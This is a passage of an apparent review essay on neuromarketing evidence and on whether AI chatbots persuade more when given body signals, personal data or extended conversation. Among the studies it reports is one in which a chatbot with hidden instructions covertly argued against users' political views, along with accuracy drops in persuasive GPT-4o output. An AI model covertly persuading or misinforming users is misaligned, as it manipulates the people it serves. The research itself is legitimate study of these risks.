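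Baldo and colleagues call the heart and EEG measures significant predictors, but neither reached the 0.05 threshold. With 15 adverts, a correlation has to be above 0.51 to reach it, so a study of this size would miss even a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time. Adding viewers makes each advert's average more precise, but a forecasting study also needs many adverts, and this one had fewer than the 26 in the 2015 study.

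The study's outcome was also a survey score. Ipsos reports that this score tracks sales, but a study that measures success with a survey can't show that body signals detect something surveys miss.

Mars, the food company, funded a study on a more suitable scale. According to the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Mars tests TV ads with neuro tools*, researchers examined more than 100 adverts for 20 brands, ran laboratory tests with over 1,000 people and compared the results with actual sales. The Advertising Research Foundation's summary says biometrics could help advertisers understand successful adverts, but that there is "no silver-bullet measure". Another of its summaries, *How Biometrics Can Capture Attention to TV Ads*, reports that heart rate was uniquely helpful in identifying ineffective adverts. This use is plausible, because viewers whose heart rate doesn't respond at all may not be paying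 attention, and an advertiser can drop a dull advert without knowing what they felt.

### Why a few brains can forecast a crowd

If people know what they like, asking them should forecast a market better than scanning them. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation of why it sometimes doesn't. They treat the value a person sees in something as the sum of two parts:

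U = V(shared) + V(individual)

A person's final choice combines an early emotional response, which most people share, and later thinking, which brings in personal memories, tastes and circumstances. In a small sample, the individual influences don't cancel out completely, and if the sample differs from the population, they bias the forecast. Measuring only the shared response would avoid both problems.

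The researchers expected to find the shared part in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and the individual part in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. They used scans from two earlier studies. In the first, people decided whether to give money to 36 film projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017) had already used these scans to forecast crowdfunding outcomes. In the second, people watched 32 YouTube videos and could skip the rest of each one after a few seconds. After exclusions, the first study had scans from 32 people and the second from 33.

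They then recruited online panels of 2,956 and 992 people to judge the same projects and videos, and tested what forecast the panels' preferences.

| Share of variation in the panel's preferences explained by | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the scanned people | 10% | 0.5% |
| Brain activity in the two regions | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

Only the nucleus accumbens contributed significantly. The medial prefrontal cortex predicted what the scanned people themselves chose, but not what the panels preferred.

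Genevsky and colleagues also divided each panel into quarters by how closely its members resembled the scanned people in age, education and other characteristics. For the film projects, the scanned people's choices forecast the responses of the most similar quarter about as well as their brain activity did, explaining 19% of the variation against 21%. In the least similar quarter, choices explained 8% and brain activity 23%. These results fit the theory, but the video results fit it less well because the scanned people's choices failed to forecast the responses of even the most similar quarter.

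The Rotterdam School of Management, where Genevsky works, made the result sound much stronger when it announced that marketers could predict which products will succeed by "scanning the brains of just a few dozen people", and that this beats traditional market research (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). The paper compared brain activity with the choices of the same 30 or so people, whereas a market researcher would normally survey many more. With 32 people making yes-or-no decisions, chance alone moves the percentage who say yes by up to about nine points either way in a typical sample. The "markets" were paid online panels whose preferences had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.24 with what happened on the real websites. An advertiser who can recruit 2,956 people online to judge film projects doesn't need a scanner to forecast their preferences.

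Still, activity in the same brain region has forecast song sales, the success of appeals for small loans, advertising elasticity, crowdfunding outcomes and video choices. Together, these studies are stronger evidence than any one of them, since the same region would be unlikely to predict such different outcomes, across different adverts, by chance. However, some of the same researchers ran several of the studies, and they looked at that region because of earlier successes.

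### What a forecast for the crowd means for one person

If this theory is right, neuroforecasting works because it discards what is peculiar to each person. Suppose the individual part of people's preferences has twice the standard deviation of the shared part. A perfect measure of the shared part would then rank adverts correctly for the whole population but explain only a fifth of the variation in what any one person likes.

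Real readings are far from perfect. Genevsky and colleagues measured how consistently people's brains responded to different film projects, and report a reliability of 0.44 for the nucleus accumbens. That figure matches the standard formula for the reliability of the whole group's average response. The same statistics imply a reliability of only about 0.025 for one person's response, so roughly 2.5% of the variation in a single person's readings comes from differences between projects that affected everyone in the same way. The rest is personal taste and noise, which are hard to separate in a brain scan.

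In the EEG study *Single-trial visually evoked potentials predict both individual choice and market outcomes*, Veillette, Heald and colleagues (2023) describe past work in which only some of the brain activity during a choice predicted how products performed on large online marketplaces. They add that such activity can predict market performance even when the market and the measured individuals prefer different things.

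Neuroforecasting mainly helps a persuader find the message that does best on average. Anyone can then send that message, including a system with no sensors, so the forecast improves an ordinary chatbot as much as one that reads the body. The body-reading system gains an extra advantage only if the signal also reveals which message suits a particular listener at that moment. The forecasts work by averaging across people, which removes that information.

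The nucleus accumbens forecasts best but is also the hardest region to reach. No consumer device can measure it, and electrodes on the scalp mostly record the outer layer of the brain. It is practical to scan a panel of 25 people once before a campaign, but not to scan a customer during a conversation.

### Forecasts from the scalp

EEG is cheaper than fMRI and much faster, and headsets can record it outside a laboratory. In *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, Kislov, Gorin and colleagues (2022) used it to test ten web banners for a food retailer. They recorded EEG and eye movements from 25 people and asked 48 others whether they liked each banner. An advertising platform then showed the banners at random to 291,301 internet users, and the researchers measured how long people stayed on the retailer's website after clicking.

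The banners were shown at random, so differences in who saw them distort this outcome less than they distort the sales data in most studies. An EEG index of engagement, which compares fast beta waves with slower alpha waves, explained 43% of the variation between banners. Whether people said they liked the banners explained almost none of it. Five EEG and eye-tracking measures together gave an adjusted R² of 0.79.

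But Kislov and colleagues fitted those five measures to ten banners. On average, five columns of random numbers would explain 56% of the variation across ten banners before adjustment. The adjustment corrects for this on average, but ten banners are still too few to be informative, and the paper reports no test on new ones. The result for the engagement index alone is more believable, but it concerns time spent on a website, which a confusing page might also increase.

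Two other studies did test their forecasts on material they had not used to build them. In *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014) measured how similarly viewers' EEG rose and fell as they watched the same thing. They tested 16 people on the first episode of *The Walking Dead* and 12 on ten adverts from the 2012 Super Bowl, then checked the result by showing the same 12 people ten adverts from the following year's game. The similarity in viewers' EEG tracked the audience size and number of tweets for the episode, and the public's ratings of the adverts.

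*Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* (2023) predicted the public's preference for commercials from how consistent each person's neural responses were when they watched the same commercial several times. The researchers combined two sets of commercials, each with different viewers, and predicted the preference for each commercial with a model fitted to all the others. They report that the predictions were good.

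Neither method would transfer easily to a conversation. Dmochowski's method needs several people to watch the same thing, but a chatbot writes a new reply for each person. The other needs one person to sit through the same message repeatedly.

The successful studies used different measurements, which is another reason for caution. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation*, a study of television audiences and Twitter activity, lists several. One group forecast film sales from how similar viewers' alpha waves were, while two others found that faster beta and gamma waves at the front of the head worked best. A group studying memory for commercials combined alpha waves with slower theta waves. EEG offers dozens of combinations of frequency and location, so a researcher with ten or twenty adverts will usually find one that fits by chance, though brains may also respond differently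 to trailers and commercials. A better test would fix one formula in advance and apply it to a hundred new adverts.

The best available summary across methods is a meta-analysis by Pamfili, Karakoç and Ülker (2026), *Neurophysiological Correlates of Consumer Responses*. It covers 22 studies, selected from 3,109 records, that used EEG, eye tracking, skin conductance or a combination. Studies that reported correlations gave a pooled correlation of about 0.33 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.61), which means that the measurement accounts for about 11% of the variation in the outcome. Studies that compared groups or conditions gave an average difference of 0.47 standard deviations. This second set showed signs of publication bias, in which studies with weak results are less likely to be published, but the effect remained significant after a correction.

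The results varied greatly between studies. The outcomes were purchase intentions, attitudes to brands, opinions of adverts and preferences, so the figure of 0.33 mostly measures how well a bodily signal agrees with what people say, and does not measure how much the signal adds to their answers. *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of the field, reports that a typical study tests about 25 to 40 people per condition in a laboratory, and that the study designs rarely show whether the brain response caused the choice.

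### Replacing the viewers with a model

Since 2025, researchers have been able to simulate brain responses instead of scanning people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts the fMRI response to video, sound and text. The model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, and it predicts responses to new material and for people it was not trained on. It also reproduced a number of classic findings about vision and language without new scans.

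An advertiser could run thousands of drafts through such a model cheaply. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) proposes going further by searching for text, images or video that produce a desired pattern of simulated activity, and suggests neuromarketing as one application. The method recovered features of news headlines' wording from the simulated brain maps, but the researchers did not test whether the headlines had the intended effect on people.

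The one direct test of whether simulated responses forecast behaviour was negative. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used TRIBE to simulate, second by second, how strongly the first minute of each of 48 popular YouTube videos would drive the brain. They compared this with YouTube's record of the moments viewers replay most. After they allowed for people's tendency to replay certain parts of any video, such as the opening, the average correlation was 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation with replays, 0.04. The simulated responses also failed to predict which videos had more views or likes, though that was a weak test because all 48 were popular.

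A model trained on the simulated brain activity predicted replays with a correlation of 0.47, which at first looked like a strong effect. But a comparison model that ignored the brain activity and predicted the average replay pattern of the other videos also scored 0.47, so the brain data had added nothing. A team that hadn't run this comparison could easily have published the first result as a success.

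This evidence is not enough to dismiss simulation. The version of TRIBE that Sahu and Pandey used covers only the brain's surface, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity has given the best forecasts. A model that included deeper regions might do better. Replays are also a poor measure of persuasion, and the study's sample was too small to exclude a true correlation of around 0.1.

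They also suggest a deeper problem with training TRIBE to predict the typical viewer. Averaging makes its predictions accurate but removes the differences between people and moments. *EEG-World* (2026) shows the same tradeoff in a model that forecasts the next few seconds of one viewer's EEG from the video and that viewer's recent brain activity. Its forecasts were 12% better correlated with the real signal than those of the strongest simpler model, but the simpler model better predicted the average response of all viewers. The model needed recordings from each individual to forecast their response, so it still required the sensor that simulation is supposed to replace.

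A simulated response also can't show the listener's present state, because the software calculates it from the message alone. Like a forecast from a scanned panel, it might still help a persuader choose a better message, but it would help a chatbot without sensors just as much.

### What vendors sell

Companies were selling these techniques long before the evidence above existed. Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015) analysed Neuro 1, the Advertising Research Foundation's trial of neuromarketing vendors. The vendors used different and often proprietary methods, and the analysis concluded that "there is no common truth" behind them. A client who hired two vendors could not assume that they were measuring the same thing. Venkatraman's team compared its 37 adverts in the follow-up trial, Neuro 2, using methods that anyone could inspect.

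*How Neuromarketing Is Redefining Ad Relevance Today* reports research by the advertising company Seedtag with Moran Cerf of Columbia University. The research found stronger attention, emotional response and neural activity when an advert matched the interest and mood of the page around it. Even if that is right, it shows only a stronger reaction, which can't stand in for sales. In the New York study, the measure that followed viewers' excitement most closely had no detectable link to whether an advert was effective.

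Realeyes, which sells emotion measurement, combined its emotion data with sales records from Mars and says the resulting models are effective at predicting which adverts raise sales. Sales are the right kind of outcome to predict, and the dataset may well be larger than any in the published studies. The useful figure would be how much better the models predict sales than a cheap survey does, for adverts the models have never seen.

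The newest claims rely on simulated brain activity. *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model* describes a tool that has a language model write 10 to 20 titles for a web page, then ranks them by the brain activity that TRIBE v2 predicts for each. The tool is meant to forecast how many people will click without a live test of the titles. The YouTube result doesn't refute this, because replays and clicks are different behaviours. But clicks are easy to measure, and showing each title to a few thousand visitors would test the forecast directly.

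### From forecasting to selling more

A forecast can increase sales if a company makes several adverts and broadcasts the one with the best prediction. The gain depends on how much the forecast improves on the method the company would otherwise use to choose. Choosing the best of several adverts can increase sales without any sensors. Surveys already help companies choose before broadcast, and online advertisers can run several versions and keep the one that sells best.

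Editing an advert to produce a stronger reaction is riskier, because a signal that forecasts sales among ordinary adverts can stop doing so once someone designs adverts to produce it. Suppose adverts that people enjoy both raise the pulse and sell more. Adding a sudden bang will raise the pulse too, but there is no reason to expect it to increase sales. Genevsky and colleagues mention a more promising case, in which loan appeals with a smiling face increased activity in the nucleus accumbens and were also more likely to receive money. But a charity could find out that smiling faces work by comparing donations, without scanning any donors.

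None of the main studies here tested whether neural data help make a better advert. The studies by Venkatraman, Baldo, Kislov and their colleagues all measured finished adverts, and the retailer's ten banners existed before anyone recorded an EEG.

The missing experiment would have three groups of editors revise the same first cut of an advert. One group would see viewers' second-by-second brain and body responses to that cut, and another would see survey answers that cost the same to collect. As a control, the third would see responses to a different advert, presented as responses to the first cut. The company would then broadcast the three versions in randomly chosen towns and compare sales. Venkatraman and colleagues also recommended allocating regions at random, because their national campaigns left no untouched towns for comparison. The experiment would need dozens of adverts, because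 editors differ in skill and a single advert could succeed by luck. A large advertiser could afford it, and the result would be more useful to a client than another correlation between sweating and excitement.

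## How persuasive AI is without body signals

A single conversation with a good chatbot that receives only typed replies moves people's opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Any gain from a sensor comes on top of that, and its size depends partly on how chatbots persuade. A better reading of feelings should help a lot if chatbots persuade by responding to how the listener feels, but it may help very little if they persuade mainly in some other way.

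### What moves people in a conversation

The best evidence on this question comes from 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in *Science*, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers separately varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the person to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

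Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, called post-training. Whoever deploys the model writes a prompt containing its instructions.

| Change to the system | Extra points of attitude change |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 (same size, different post-training) | 3.5 |
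| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion, for open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Information about the person added the least, although the team used it in three ways. They put each person's starting attitude and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on past conversations labelled with such details, and trained the reply-picking model on them too. The details also included nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party.

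The reply-picking method resembles what a body-reading persuader would do, but it uses only words. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person would move, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. A pulse reading could be another input to such a predictor. The method helped open-source models considerably, and raised a model small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Some of the gain probably came from replies that would have worked better on anyone, so these figures overstate the value of adapting to one listener. But the predictor could choose only among drafts that followed the same strategy, and a wider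 choice might have helped more.

The team also tested eight persuasion strategies. Two of them depend heavily on the listener. Moral reframing ties an argument to the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader asks about the person's experiences and listens without judging. Both did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. The best strategy was to supply facts. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change.

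When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though, since a model told to make information up produced more falsehoods without changing more minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they were initially opposed.

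### Against debate champions and canvassers

Skilled human persuaders notice irritation or boredom and change course, which might help the best of them match an AI that gives people many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 18,978 text conversations. The persuaders argued for ten British policy positions, and the debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue best. The table gives each group's effect compared with a non-political chat.

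| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Points of attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (first two studies) | | 13.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they used more facts in their messages, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. No individual debater, canvasser or online worker clearly outperformed the AI.

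Speed and length explain most of the gap. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its effect by 4.2 points, so that it exactly tied with the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The drop works out to about 0.17 points per claim lost, roughly half the rate in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that each additional claim adds less. Because the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

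When the AI had to slow down, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7 points.

Emotional skill did not help the humans much either. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. The AI still led by 6.0 points in those conversations, and these persuaders did no better than those who led with information. They had only text, with no face or voice to read, but Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study of video conversations in which adding careful, non-judgemental listening did not make people more persuasive.

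The fundraising result is harder to attribute to polite survey answers, because the test involved money. After a conversation, each person could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects shrink with time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

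### When nobody asked to be persuaded

All of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Most conversations with chatbots are about something else, so a company that wanted to influence its users would have to insert its argument into them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that works.

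Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Another group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A third group used the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

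Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.49, or about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the effect in the text experiments in Britain.

Velez and colleagues also describe the results as 1 and 21 percentage points, which makes the open conversation look more powerful than the change in attitudes does. They calculated these figures after the experiment by treating one question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a ballot. Supporters counted as a yes and everyone else, including neutral people, as a no, so someone who moved from neutral to mild support added a whole vote. The figures are useful for thinking about referendums, but they don't measure how far attitudes moved.

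The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked the issue for its links to jobs and money and had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the assistant's sentences naming it totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Both models that ran the service could persuade people when they discussed the issue openly. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation about basic income with either model moved people's views by more than half a standard deviation.

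Scarcity is only part of the explanation, because a passing remark also persuades much less than an argument does. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third but were persuaded no more. Even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

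People in the covert group had only two or three relevant conversations in eight weeks, so the assistant had few moments to choose from when trying to persuade them. A sensor would not fix this, because a pulse reading can't make anyone ask about the economy. People in this group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though they used it as much as the others did during the study.

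A determined company might still get stronger results. The instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models for persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. Rosenberg's imagined glasses would start the conversation themselves, which would solve the problem of finding an opening but make the attempt to persuade easier to notice.

### What knowing the person adds

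Personalisation is the closest thing to body-reading that researchers have studied thoroughly. They disagree about whether it works, largely because teams compared it with different things.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues. One group got a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age or party. A second group got the best general message GPT-4 could write, and a third got a message tailored to facts about someone else.

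| Message | Points of attitude change |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the right person | 4.83 |
| General | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the wrong person | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did no better than the general ones, and more facts didn't help. The bottom row is the most relevant to body-reading systems, because tailoring a message to the wrong facts is like having a chatbot respond to someone else's heartbeat. Correct tailoring seems to add 1.7 points compared with that group but lose 1.4 compared with the general message. Chance could explain either difference, but the wrongly tailored messages were clearly worse than the general ones. A sham signal can therefore make a system worse than it would be with no signal, so an experiment that compares only real signals with sham ones may credit the sensor with an advantage it doesn't have. Such an experiment needs a third group whose chatbot gets no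 signals and no instructions to adapt.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues got a result more favourable to targeting, though they are sometimes cited for the same conclusion. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video adverts on two issues to more than 23,000 people to learn which adverts worked on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new people either the best single advert, a random one, or the one their model predicted would suit them. Choosing adverts by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Adding more traits brought no further gain.

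The benefit of targeting also differed between the two issues. Velez and colleagues point out that both random and well-chosen adverts moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on immigration clearly shifted only with targeting. This makes sense if an argument about immigration that persuades one party's voters puts off the other's. Knowing the listener helps when people react in different directions, and reading body signals can help only under the same condition. A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms. If the best single advert moves people by 2 points, targeting adds 1.4 points.

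Tappin's team had a large advantage over GPT-4 because they had measured what would persuade a person, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of facts. A persuader with a heart-rate sensor would start in GPT-4's position, with a reading but no record of which arguments work at which pulse.

The persuasion profiles that Maurits Kaptein and his colleagues described go further because they are built from each person's own responses, so they need no theory of how age or personality affects persuasion. This suits repeated requests, such as reminders to exercise, because each reminder also tests what works on that person, but it suits a single argument about foreign policy much less, since the system gets one attempt. Measuring bodily reactions probably wouldn't make such a profile quicker to build, since those reactions did not clearly match people's susceptibility in Spelt's oral-care experiment.

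### Why some studies found more

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from four studies with 1,788 people. They had ChatGPT and its predecessor write adverts for people with particular personalities, such as one iPhone advert for someone enthusiastic and outgoing and another for someone reserved and quiet. Extraverts preferred the first and introverts the second. The same pattern held for openness to new experiences, but not for agreeableness.

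In several of these tests, people marked a scale with one advert at each end. This shows which of two opposite adverts a person prefers, but not whether either would do better than a plain advert.

The evidence that matching messages raise what people would pay is weaker than the evidence that they raise ratings. In one test, each person saw every iPhone advert, and people who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the extravert advert. In a later, preregistered test with 320 people, each person saw only one version. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but the match had no significant effect on what they would pay, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a modest effect. Only the fourth study compared adverts written for each individual with generic ones. It used adverts for trainers and a weekend in Rome, and Matz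 and colleagues count it as further support for personalisation.

Teeny and Matz argued that the demographic facts Hackenburg and Margetts had used were too crude to be useful. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that such facts strongly shape political opinions and are the ones campaigns can get, and that their experiment had measured attitude change directly. The 2025 experiments weaken the complaint about crude data, because the models had people's own explanations of their views and still gained less than half a point. The experiments did not test personality, so the complaint may still hold for consumer products.

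*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a modest advantage for political adverts that matched the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove this advantage. Matz and colleagues likewise found that telling people an AI had tailored the adverts made no detectable difference, so personalisation may not depend on secrecy. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies with more than 11,000 people, in which personalised adverts did slightly better than generic ones because people felt the message was relevant to them.

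### The "65 per cent" claim

Press reports have described personalised AI content as "65 per cent more persuasive". The closest figure in the research is 64.4%, from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the debate experiment that Rosenberg cites in his warning. The link is a guess, because 64.4 would normally round to 64.

Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a proposition, such as that students should wear uniforms, against either a person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate, on a scale from 1 to 5.

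When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. Leaving out ties, this means the personalised AI was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644), compared with 50% if the two were equally persuasive.

The 64% figure is the share of contests won, not an increase in persuasiveness. The comparison was with human opponents, so the figure combines the benefit of using GPT-4 with the benefit of personal information. In the simpler analysis that Salvi and colleagues offer as a guide, the personalised AI's advantage over humans was 0.36 steps on the five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100.

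Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected odds are 48.7% higher with the information, with a confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. By the same arithmetic, personalised GPT-4 would beat plain GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range from 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated each version, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a large one.

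The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, which is what chatbots do best. In such short exchanges, a well-chosen angle may matter more. This might explain why Salvi's estimate is higher than the 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments, where the chatbots could write at length.

The claim may also come from Tappin's 70% figure. It is a relative gain over the best general message, but it comes from choosing between existing video adverts that AI did not write.

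### What words and voice already give away

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes Jacob Teeny's view that people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, so their chat histories reveal their feelings. These messages often include the cause of the feeling, so a persuader can learn far more from "I'm furious about my rent" than from a heart rate of 95.

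It is harder to establish how accurately models read these cues during persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers almost always record outcomes such as attitude change and leave out the psychological processes behind them. Someone's attitude may therefore shift by ten points without the researchers learning whether the model judged their mood correctly. The fundraising experiment offers indirect evidence, since people rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers even though it had only their text to go on. But an AI can seem empathetic without reading emotion accurately, and people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their conversation partner more highly.

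A spoken conversation gives an AI more information than a written one, because the microphone that picks up the words also picks up pitch, pace and hesitation. A voice assistant therefore gets some of the same information about arousal that a wristband would provide.

A working wristband may add nothing if the chatbot can already judge the listener's state from the conversation. Suppose a listener is equally likely to be calm or agitated. The chatbot's judgment from the conversation is right 75% of the time, and the wristband is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When the two agree, the chatbot becomes more confident, but its judgment stays the same. When they disagree, the conversation is still more likely to be right. For example, if the words suggest agitation and the wristband suggests calm, the odds of agitation are 3 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 2 to 1. The chatbot's best guess is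 therefore the same with or without the wristband, and its accuracy stays at 75%.

A wristband can still help when the chatbot is unsure how someone feels from their words alone. If the words suggest agitation with only 55% confidence, a contrary reading from the wristband should change the chatbot's judgement. Sensors therefore help most with people who say little or hide their feelings, and least with people who are already arguing.

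When a listener says nothing, a body sensor doesn't have to compete with words as a source of information. But the chatbot also loses the persuasive advantage of conversation, which for GPT-4o was about three points over a fixed message. A sensor that made up for the missing replies could recover about that much at most.

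## Experiments in which AI content responded to body signals

Only one published experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, seems to have compared a language model with and without access to people's body signals and measured their opinions. Other researchers have made pictures, films, quizzes and games respond to the body, but they measured things like correct answers or enjoyment.

### Four debates in a headset

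Wei and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels. Each person rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media on a scale from 1 to 7, and chose four on which they had a clear opinion. In each of four spoken conversations lasting six to eight minutes, GPT-4 Turbo argued against a different one of these opinions. After each conversation, participants rated the statement again and how persuasive the chatbot had been, also from 1 to 7.

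Each person had four conversations, two before and two after the experimenter announced that the chatbot was about to start using their pulse and pupils. In each pair, the model received heart and pupil readings during one conversation but not the other. People wore the same headset throughout, so the equipment didn't reveal which conversations used the readings.

| | Without readings | With readings |
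|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before the announcement | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Conversations in which people moved towards the chatbot's position | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 |
| Conversations in which opinions stayed the same | 28 of 46 | 16 of 47 |
| Conversations in which people moved away from it | 6 of 46 | 6 of 47 |

The last three rows cover the whole session but exclude three conversations in which the person started at the neutral midpoint and so had no opposing side to move towards.

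Before the announcement, the readings raised the persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole session, opinions moved 0.57 steps further towards the chatbot's position when it had the readings (0.06 to 1.07). That extra shift is a little under ten points out of 100, about as much as some chatbots achieve in total without any sensor. Such a large gain from two noisy signals would be surprising.

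Both versions had ratings below the midpoint of 4. Some of the movement in both columns would probably have happened without any persuasion, because people who start with a strong opinion often give a milder answer the second time, which counts as movement towards the chatbot. Wei and colleagues had no neutral conversation to measure this effect, but it should be the same for both versions, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

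### What the readings came with

Only the chatbot with readings also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so either the readings or the instructions could have caused the difference.

In a pilot by Wei and colleagues, five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with a raised heart rate and the emotion the person reported. The researchers generated replies to these remarks, varying separately whether the AI received the heart-rate readings and whether it was instructed to use them. Four judges who did not know how each reply had been generated then decided whether it adapted to the person's emotion.

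| What the model received | Judgements that found emotion-based adaptation, out of 252 |
|---|---|
| Readings and instruction | 251 |
| Instruction only | 38 |
| Readings only | 7 |
| Neither | 18 |

The instruction had little visible effect without the signals, but this does not show that the signals helped the model respond to what people actually felt. The judges were looking for adaptation, and a reply can adapt to an emotion the person does not have. The model can't check whose heart readings it receives, so it would probably have adapted just as visibly to a stranger's readings under the same instruction. The pilot also did not measure persuasion, and the main experiment dropped the conditions in the two middle rows of the table.

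Apart from resting averages, the model received only the standard deviation of each signal, which measures how much it varied during the turn. A heart that speeds up by ten beats a minute can have the same standard deviation as one that slows down by ten, so without an average for the turn, the model could not tell whether the heart was beating faster than at rest. In the pilot, the judges had preferred replies based on this measure to replies based on four alternatives, but they were choosing the reply that best matched a reported emotion, not the most persuasive one.

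Each reading also covered the whole period from the chatbot's message to the end of the person's spoken answer. People had 50 seconds to reply, with a flashing red light to remind them. Talking and hurrying both affect the pulse, so a large variation could have come from answering rather than from the argument.

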